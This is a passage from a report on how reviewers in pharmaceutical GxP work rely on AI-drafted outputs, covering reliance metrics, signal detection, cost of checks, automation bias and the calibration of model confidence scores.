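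In the remaining 5 cases, both are wrong. Because there are only two categories, she and the tool agree on the wrong rating, and nothing prompts her to look again. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. For a quality unit, though, these 5 errors matter as much as the others. If she lets them stand, she has caught 8 of the tool's 15 errors, or 53%, well below what her RSR suggests. Researchers disagree on how to treat these cases. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and another ten use a definition that would class accepting these shared errors as over-reliance.

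Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them by design. With plain advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. This means people switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them and in about 28% of the cases where it would have misled them. Because these rates are so close, I doubt the researchers' interpretation of the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants may simply have disliked changing their minds. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, the switching rates were 39% and 31%, which looks more like people telling good advice from bad, though the rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

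The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples followed good advice more often than people who saw feature-based explanations (a higher RAIR), but resisted bad advice less often than people who saw no explanation (a lower RSR).

Both measures depend on a first judgement, which 20 of the 22 reviewed studies recorded but most GxP workflows do not. In both the case-intake pilot and the deviation report described earlier, the AI's version came first. When a processor accepts "non-serious", there is no record of what she would have chosen alone. A company could collect blind first judgements for a sample of classifications. For a drafted investigation, however, someone would have to write a complete second report, which would use up the time the tool was supposed to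 save.

### When the AI goes first

A company without first judgements can still measure how its reviewers treat right and wrong outputs if it knows which are which, for instance because it planted the errors. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-rejection rate, F, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes.

Signal detection theory turns these rates into two separate properties of the reviewer. It assumes that each output strikes her as more or less suspicious and that she rejects everything above a certain threshold. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Her ability to tell them apart is called d' ("d-prime"), and the position of her threshold is called the criterion, c:

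d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, d' is zero. c is negative if she tends to reject outputs and positive if she tends to accept them. Some studies, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), reverse the sign, so a negative value means that a person tends to accept the AI's advice.

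Suppose two reviewers each see the same 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. One is sceptical of everything, and the other discriminates.

| | Errors caught, of 40 | Right outputs rejected, of 960 | H | F | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 38 | 768 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Discriminating reviewer | 34 | 48 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | 0.30 |

Judged by detection rate alone, the sceptic is better. But he catches only 4 more errors while wrongly rejecting 720 more correct outputs, which is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 180 times as much harm as a false rejection. Even then, asking the discriminating reviewer to lower her threshold for rejection would be better. With the same d', she could catch 95% of errors, as the sceptic does, while rejecting about 144 correct outputs instead of his 768.

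Accuracy is a poor guide to appropriate reliance. The discriminating reviewer handles 94.6% of the outputs correctly, but someone who accepts all 1,000 without reading them scores 96%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies reporting only accuracy and agreement with the AI can't show whether a system's design has shifted people's threshold.

A warning might have changed how readily the Purolea owner challenged the tool's output (c), but it would have left her ability to detect missing regulatory requirements (d') close to zero.

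If a reviewer finds every planted error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction that replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. Someone who finds 10 out of 10 errors gets an H of 0.95. With so few errors, d' is a rough estimate. The formulas also assume a single scale of suspicion, which is hard to defend for a mix of invented sentences and missing ones, so it makes sense to calculate d' separately for each type.

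### A wrong output that nothing contradicted

A doctor reports that a patient developed a rash, and the tool marks the case as non-serious. The case processor reads the letter, finds no mention of a hospital stay, danger to life or lasting harm, and accepts the label. Three weeks later the doctor writes again to say that the patient had spent two nights in hospital.

Judged by the outcome, the processor over-relied on the tool. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. It can also classify identical decisions differently. In their example, an AI recommends approving two loan applications with identical details. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the advice counts as appropriate only for the first loan.

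Some researchers prefer a strategy-graded definition, under which reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's recommendation when it can be expected to do better than she would. For example, if the AI is right 99.999% of the time and she is unsure and would be right 60% of the time, she should follow it, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case.

This is the fairer way to judge a reviewer, but it needs two restrictions in GxP work. First, an engineer who never opens the maintenance log won't see anything in it that contradicts the draft, so the available evidence has to include the records that the procedure tells her to consult and the rules that her job requires her to know. Otherwise, the Purolea owner's reliance on her AI agent would count as appropriate. Second, a tool's good average performance doesn't entitle anyone to sign an unchecked statement into a record.

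The outcome still matters to the company. It has to correct and report the rash case, record the error as the tool's, and consider asking doctors about hospital stays from the start. But it has no reason to retrain the processor.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to calculate how much a reviewer loses compared with someone who makes ideal use of the evidence. Suppose an engineer and a tool disagree on whether each of 100 deviations is minor or major, so exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty come from filling lines, where the tool is right in 90% of disagreements, and forty from packaging lines, where it is right in 20%. An ideal reviewer follows the tool on filling and the engineer on packaging, and gets 54 + 32 = 86 right. Always following the tool would give 62, so case-by-case judgement can add at most 24 correct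 decisions.

Now take a real reviewer who follows the tool 70 times, in 50 of the filling cases and 20 of the packaging cases. On average she gets 66 right. If she had followed the tool equally often but in the best 70 cases, she would have got 80. Guo and colleagues divide her shortfall accordingly:

Reliance loss = (86 − 80) / 24 = 0.25

Discrimination loss = (80 − 66) / 24 ≈ 0.58

She follows the tool somewhat too often, but most of her loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Even the ideal reviewer gets 14 deviations wrong, and in 6 of them she accepts a wrong rating from the tool that nothing in the file gave her reason to doubt. Judged by outcomes alone, those 6 would be over-reliance, but under this scheme they aren't a loss.

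Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original study suggested that explanations hadn't helped because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference.

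If every question is a different text, nobody can calculate how often the AI is right about questions just like it. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues therefore let the ideal decision-maker know which answers turned out to be right. This is a weakness because it brings hindsight back in, although they report the same conclusions with a coarser method that groups similar cases. A company with 300 deviation reports, no two alike, would have the same difficulty. It would probably need experts to judge what each file supported without telling them how the case ended.

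### When a check is worth its cost

Often the evidence isn't in front of the reviewer, and she has to decide whether to go and get it. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output passes, and C the cost of a particular check. Let d be the chance that this check finds the error if there is one. (This d is a simple probability, not the d' above.)

If she accepts the output unchecked, the expected loss is p × L. If she checks it, she pays C and is left with the errors that the check misses, which makes C + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

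C + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

and subtracting the right-hand term that both sides share leaves

p × d × L > C

C includes the reviewer's time and the cost of any right outputs that she rejects as a result of the check.

In a low-stakes example with invented figures, an LLM assigns search keywords to closed deviation reports so that investigators can find similar cases. It gets 5% of the keywords wrong, a check would find 90% of the errors, and each wrong keyword costs €20 in extra searching. Checking a keyword therefore saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × €20 = €0.90, but it takes two minutes of a reviewer's time, which cost €2, so checking every keyword would waste money. If the company later uses the same keywords to count recurring faults and trigger CAPA, a wrong keyword could cost more, so L rises and the company has to redo the calculation.

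The high-stakes example is the sentence about air monitoring in the filling-line report. Suppose the tool invents such a result in 2% of reports, and opening the monitoring record exposes 80% of the inventions. Suppose also that a wrongly released batch costs €500,000, not counting harm to patients. The check is then worth an average of €8,000 per report, and it takes fifteen minutes, which costs €15. It would remain worthwhile until the error rate fell below about 1 in 27,000. Showing that the tool was that good would take about 80,000 test reports without an error, by the same reasoning that required 300 cracked vials to rule out a 1% miss rate.

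In the same example, reading the draft a second time without opening the monitoring record will almost never expose an invented result, so d is close to zero and the second reading is worth almost nothing, however large L is. A company that responds to high stakes by requiring another signature may be adding a check of this kind.

These quantities also determine how suspicious a reviewer should be. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the best threshold as a function of how common the targets are, how well the person can tell targets from non-targets, and the ratio of costs to benefits. For the discriminating reviewer above, if missing an error is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold (c) is about −0.53. At that threshold, she would catch roughly 97% of the errors and reject 21% of the correct outputs. Her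 current threshold therefore makes her too willing to accept outputs.

Reviewers already weigh effort against benefit, as Raees and Papangelis point out, but they don't necessarily use the company's figures. The reviewer spends the fifteen minutes herself, while the loss from a bad batch falls mainly on patients and the company. This difference, which experiments on over-reliance have examined, is one reason a reviewer may skip a check late on a Friday afternoon even when the company's figures clearly justify it.

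The rule also undervalues checks because it treats each output separately. If a reviewer finds that the tool underrates packaging deviations, she has learned something about every packaging deviation it has rated. A company should therefore check a sample of outputs even where individual checks aren't worthwhile under the rule, or it won't notice when p changes.

### Accepting, checking or refusing

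A reviewer can also set the output aside and have a person do the work. That costs M, and the person may also make an error, with probability q, so the expected loss is M + q × L. Setting the output aside makes sense when this is less than the expected loss that remains with the best available check.

Suppose a tool proposes a root cause for a jam on a new type of machine. Such proposals are wrong 30% of the time, a wrong cause leads to €20,000 in repeat failures, and a €100 review would find half of the errors. Using the proposal with that review has an expected cost of €3,100. Investigating from scratch costs €800 and has a 5% chance of error, which brings its expected cost to €1,800, so the reviewer should refuse the proposal. If a technician who knows the machine could find 90% of the errors for the same €100, the expected cost of using the proposal would drop to €700, and it would be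 worth keeping.

| Action | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Accept without an individual check | The output is within the intended use, testing and recent samples give a reliable p, no check is worth its cost, and no rule requires a review |
| Check | At least one check is worth its cost, the reviewer has the sources and knowledge to do it, and the remaining risk is lower than without the tool |
| Refuse | The output is outside the intended use, or nobody can do a check that finds the likely errors, or doing the work by hand has a lower expected loss |

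The condition about rules limits how often a company can accept output unchecked. Given FDA's demands after the Purolea case, a drug maker in the United States that followed the arithmetic for the keywords would be taking a legal risk unless it was sure that the keywords didn't count as GMP work. For output that someone has to review anyway, the rule can still help the reviewer decide how deeply to review it and which records to open.

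Many of the inputs will be guesses. Nobody can put a defensible price on an injured patient, but in the air-monitoring example the check would still be worthwhile if L were a hundred times smaller. The estimate of p needs more care because it has to fit the particular output under review. The reviewer may start from the tool's test results and refine the estimate using the tool's confidence score. But if the draft records a line stoppage of 22 minutes and the machine's log records 52, the average error rate of 2% no longer applies, and the reviewer has to find out which figure is right before she signs.

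## Why reviewers accept wrong output

A reviewer can have the right record available and still sign a draft that contradicts it. Psychologists have studied this behaviour as automation bias since the 1990s, at first with cockpit computers. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag. A case processor commits the first kind by accepting "non-serious" although the letter mentions a hospital stay. The second kind occurs when software that checks a batch record for blank fields misses one, and the reviewer who relies on it misses it too. An error of omission in this sense is different from an omission in a draft, which is a missing fact.

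*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer that monitored a simulated flight and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only the instruments performed better.

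Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained both kinds of error by attention. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention away from the task that the automation seems to be handling. They may also look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows. On this account, even a diligent and knowledgeable reviewer can miss an error, and several ordinary features of review work make such misses more likely.

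### A run of correct outputs

Suppose a case processor checks the hospital admission dates a tool has extracted against the doctors' letters. The first 300 are right. With a queue of cases waiting, she starts to glance at the letters instead of reading them. If she misses a wrong date, she takes it for another correct one, so nothing prompts her to start reading the letters again.

A reviewer can sensibly check somewhat less when errors are rarer, because each check is less likely to find one. But her estimate of the error rate is then based partly on cases she hardly checked. If a software update or a new type of letter makes the tool worse, she may not notice.

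For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, which describes how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
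| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is probably smaller in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the researchers only simulated the AI, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. All 50 mammograms came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 difficult ones without one. And because everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, it doesn't show how much that run contributed to the effect.

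A company could accidentally create a similar run by introducing a safety tool with a demonstration on ten easy case reports. Processors may then begin their real work trusting the tool too much.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

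Self-reports like these can show how people experience their work and what they think they check, but not whether the AI's output was wrong or whether more thought would have exposed the error. The correlation could also arise because people who remember a task as easy report both high confidence in the AI and little critical thinking, even if their confidence had no effect on how carefully they checked.

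People can also misremember what they checked. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures, the pilots tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that weren't there. Similarly, an engineer could say in good faith that she saw the air-monitoring result in the record when she had only read it in the draft.

### A proposed answer

Anchoring happens when a first number or proposal pulls a later judgement towards it. Suppose more than 10 colonies on a culture plate trigger an investigation, and a microbiologist counting without image software would find 12. If the software first shows her a count of 8, she may take two doubtful specks for dust and settle on 10, which is too few to trigger an investigation.

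Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this pull in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44.

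For example, if an expert estimates 20% alone and the AI shows 40%, then, leaving aside the model's constant term, the final estimate is

0.55 × 20% + 0.44 × 40% ≈ 29%

Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so using the AI's number here would reverse the decision on whether the sample is suitable.

Moving towards advice can improve an estimate, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. The experts' estimates did become more accurate with the AI. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, though less strongly. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

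Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 changed estimates by 560 assessments to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. This understates how often a wrong AI estimate misleads an expert, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. But some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people often give different estimates when they see the same image twice.

A reviewer can also reject one part of a wrong proposal and accept another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations.

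An engineer might overrule the tool and rate a deviation as major, but keep the operator retraining that the tool proposed as CAPA. Someone who looked only at the rating would conclude that she had challenged the tool.

### Something missing

Some software for batch record review flags the entries that need attention. A reviewer who has resolved six flags may feel finished even if the software missed a seventh problem, which she might have found if she had read the whole record without flags.

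*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They assessed 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system. Of the cancers the system failed to mark, the median share the readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the system.

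The readers did better when the AI's error was visible. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared (their specificity) rose from 21% to 39%. In one such case, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false finding when working alone, but only two did when the AI had marked three regions as suspicious. This may be because a visible mark gives the reader a specific place to inspect and a claim to reject.

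The experiment was small, and all ten readers worked without AI first, so a change between the two rounds could have causes other than the AI. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers had deliberately included many that it got wrong. Eye-tracking gave some support to the attention account, but the difference was slight. On the cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it.

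When a draft leaves out a fact, the reviewer has no flag to prompt a check and, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes, no passage to inspect. A safety narrative that describes the patient's rash, treatment and recovery but omits a second medicine can seem complete, even if every sentence is true. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that evaluations now find omissions to be the most common failure in language models' summaries of patient records.

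Exponent's suggestion that people are worse at finding omissions than other errors is less certain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. If that is typical, omissions get past reviewers partly because drafts contain so many of them.

### Rare errors

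The low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects on a noisy background. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

When people expect few targets, they seem to need stronger evidence before reporting one and to stop searching sooner. Some misses may also be hasty responses that people would correct if they had another chance.

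The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), people searched for prohibited items in a baggage-screening game. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Each tenfold drop in frequency reduced the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

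The rarity of each type of error may therefore matter, as well as the tool's overall error rate. A safety tool might make some error in 2% of cases but miss a pregnancy in only one case in 5,000. Processors used to wrong dates and misspelt drug names may be poorly prepared to notice the missing pregnancy, even though it matters far more.

The low-prevalence effect also means a better tool can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer catches 90% of them, so 5 get through. A new version makes only 5 errors, but she catches 60% of them, so 2 get through. A tenfold drop in the tool's errors therefore cuts the errors that get through by a factor of only 2.5.

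Sorting outputs by risk also changes prevalence. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may cause radiologists to shift their threshold without realising it. If a manufacturer sent only "undecided" vials to an inspector, she would see more defects than in an ordinary batch and might become more willing to reject. An inspector who got the vials the model had passed might become less willing.

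Visual inspection of vials closely resembles these experiments, but reading a deviation report is less similar because the reviewer isn't scanning for one familiar kind of object. The size of the effect could be quite different when reviewing reports.

### Time pressure

A quality reviewer has three batches to release by the end of the day. She opens the air-monitoring record for the first batch, which takes fifteen minutes to check. By the third, it is evening and fifteen minutes are harder to spare, so she relies on the summary in the AI draft.

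Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 under time pressure and 0.41 without it. They replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one equally often, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But in those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

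With only 19 cases in each condition, the comparison is rough. The countdown is also a poor imitation of a working day, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, because the pressure in clinical practice usually comes from the number of cases. Unlike the pathologists, a reviewer with a full queue can decide which checks to skip. She may skip those she thinks least likely to reveal an error, and these may be the checks that seem unnecessary after a long run of correct outputs.

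### Fluent text

An operator writes, "Stopper jam, cleared, restarted ok." An LLM expands this to say that the operator cleared the jam in accordance with the procedure and restarted the line after confirming that the equipment was in suitable condition. The LLM's version sounds more trustworthy, but it contains two claims that the operator never made.

When a colleague writes a precise and orderly report, the style is some evidence of care, because writing that way usually takes knowledge and effort. An LLM can produce the same style from poor notes, so reviewers who judge a text partly by its style may trust LLM drafts too much.

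There is little direct evidence that fluent language makes reviewers more likely to accept wrong output. Sánchez found no study that tested whether it increases automation bias. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* repeats the warning that fluent output encourages people to accept it too early, but traces that warning to opinion pieces and surveys. To test this properly, researchers would have to give reviewers the same wrong statements in both polished and clumsy prose.

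There is better evidence about source passages, which also make an answer look reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answers.

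The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, a physician was right and the LLM was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage supported the LLM's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support.

No passage could have truly supported a wrong answer, so one about the right disease or drug may have been enough to make the answer look well founded. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control how supportive the passages seemed. A physician who found the LLM's answer convincing for other reasons might have judged its sources more favorably.

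The same risk exists in a deviation report. If the draft cites section 6.2 of the cleaning procedure, and that section covers cleaning the filling line, the reviewer may not notice that it contains nothing about the thirty-minute limit.

Professionals don't always include an LLM's advice in their work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wasn't designed to find the occasional wrong suggestion that a physician accepts.

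### Whether expertise or instruction protects reviewers

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias occurs in both experts and novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Later results mostly support the conclusion that both groups are affected, but also show that experience can make a considerable difference.

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely). Across four experience groups, from under five years to over fifteen, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience.

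The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable 7 times out of 30, compared with 19 without AI. Moderately experienced readers did so 14 times, compared with 18 without AI. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without AI.

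This finding comes from too few readers to establish that experts are immune, and the experts in the mammography experiment clearly weren't. It also concerns wrong marks, which a reader can inspect and reject. The ten screening readers were experienced too, and they still missed many cancers when the AI left them unmarked. Experience may therefore protect more against commission errors than against omission errors, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

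Instructions may have a similar limit. In a later experiment on two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews were as likely as individuals to make both kinds of error. In a more recent trial, physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI course still reasoned less accurately when an LLM gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

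Making people accountable doesn't necessarily help either. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of their pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this was an after-the-fact analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Still, the attempt's lack of effect is a reason to doubt that a signature line alone will make a reviewer check more.

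So Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion holds in the sense that neither experience nor instruction reliably removes automation bias, but that doesn't make a newcomer and a specialist equally good choices for a review.

### Giving up on a good tool

People can also react too strongly to an error. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

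Suppose a safety tool mislabels 2% of cases, while people working by hand mislabel 5%. The tool then marks a death as non-serious, and the case processors stop trusting it. If they go back to manual work, they will make 50 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 20. Going back may still be right if the tool's errors are much more harmful, or if the mislabelled death reveals a fault that affects many other cases. The company has to investigate the error to find out.

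Professionals often reject correct advice even when they haven't seen the tool fail. In the dermatology experiment, physicians kept their answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and the LLM was right. Nobody had told them which answers were right, so they weren't reacting to errors the researchers had pointed out. They may have trusted their own judgement more, as people commonly do with advice from others.

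Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

Low use of a tool isn't always under-reliance, either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and edited nearly all of those they did use. If a draft lacked the patient's latest test results, the clinician was right to rewrite it.

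Over-reliance and aversion can exist in the same department because a reviewer usually learns only about the errors she catches. A processor who found a mislabelled death last month may now recheck every seriousness label. Her colleague has missed three wrong dates and heard nothing about them, so he checks dates less and less. Both are responding sensibly to what they have seen, but they haven't seen enough to know how often the tool is wrong.

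### Students, clinicians and GxP reviewers

The 1999 flight experiment used students, and the baggage study used people playing a game. The experiments on anchoring, missing flags and LLM advice used clinicians, and Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots. None of these experiments tested people doing GxP work. The case-intake pilot in the CIOMS report did involve safety professionals, but the report gives no detection rate for them.

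Clinicians are more comparable to GxP reviewers than students are, because they have professional knowledge and are used to their decisions having consequences. But their task differs from most GxP reviews. A radiologist who doubts an AI suggestion can often only re-examine the same image, whereas an engineer who doubts the length of a stoppage can check the machine's log. The log should make a wrong figure easier to reject, but only if something prompts the engineer to open it.

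## What confidence scores, explanations and a second answer tell the reviewer

An engineer who has the machine's log at hand may still need a reason to check it. Many AI tools provide signals that could give her one, such as a confidence score, highlighted words, a written explanation or a citation. She can also ask the tool the same question again or challenge its answer. Each of these helps only if its result tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. For example, a tidy explanation doesn't help her find the drafts with errors if every draft comes with one.

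### Confidence scores and calibration

A tool's confidence scores are calibrated if the share of correct outputs at each score equals that score. Suppose three tools each assign a cause, such as equipment, material or operator, to the same ten deviations. Each gets seven right, but their scores differ.

| Tool | Scores | Right outputs | Calibrated | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | Yes | 0.21 |
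| B | 100% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5 and 2 of 5 | Yes | 0.12 |
| C | 95% on all ten | 7 of 10 | No | 0.27 |

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a lower score is better. For tool B, the five right outputs at 100% add nothing, the two right ones at 40% add 0.36 each, and the three wrong ones at 40% add 0.16 each. The sum is 1.20, and dividing by the ten outputs gives a score of 0.12.

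Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer find errors because every output has the same score. With tool B, a reviewer finds all three errors by reading five outputs. AUC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Tool A has an AUC of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and tool B has an AUC of 0.86.

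Scores can also be calibrated across a company but too high at one of its sites. Suppose 1,000 classifications all have a score of 90%. At the site that fills vials, 760 of 800 are right (95%), and at the packaging site, 140 of 200 are right (70%). Overall, 900 of 1,000 are right, which matches the score. But a packaging reviewer who relies on the score will expect 10% of the site's classifications to be wrong, when 30% are.

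How well confidence scores match accuracy also depends on how hard the question is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions. On the hardest version of a task about predicting how long someone will live, their average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of being right was 9.6%. If a GxP tool behaves like this, its scores are most misleading for unusual deviations, where a reviewer most needs a warning.

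### Where the score comes from

A classifier scores each category, and its raw scores often need correcting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that their text classifier's scores were poorly calibrated and corrected them with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the accuracy seen around that score in a set of labelled cases. A company can do this with its own labelled cases. But the correction never reverses the order of the scores, so it won't help if the classifier scores its errors as highly as its correct outputs.

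The probability a language model assigns to each token, or piece of text, can also serve as a score. When the whole answer is one word, such as "major", its probability gives some indication of whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this probability separated right from wrong answers for three older models on exam and trivia questions, and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78.

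For a drafted report, token probabilities are much harder to interpret. A true sentence may have a low probability because it could be worded many other ways, and a stock sentence about air monitoring may have a high one even if nobody took a measurement. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the "undecided" outcome in draft Annex 22 depends on a reliable internal sign of error, which LLMs may lack. Many commercial providers also don't show customers these probabilities.

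A model's stated confidence is more text that it generates when someone asks how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A company that switches to a cheaper version of its model may therefore need to discard what it knew about the old model's confidence scores.

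A high confidence score is more reliable from some models than from others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that required filling in missing parts of proofs. At the highest confidence level, the gap was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 but 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

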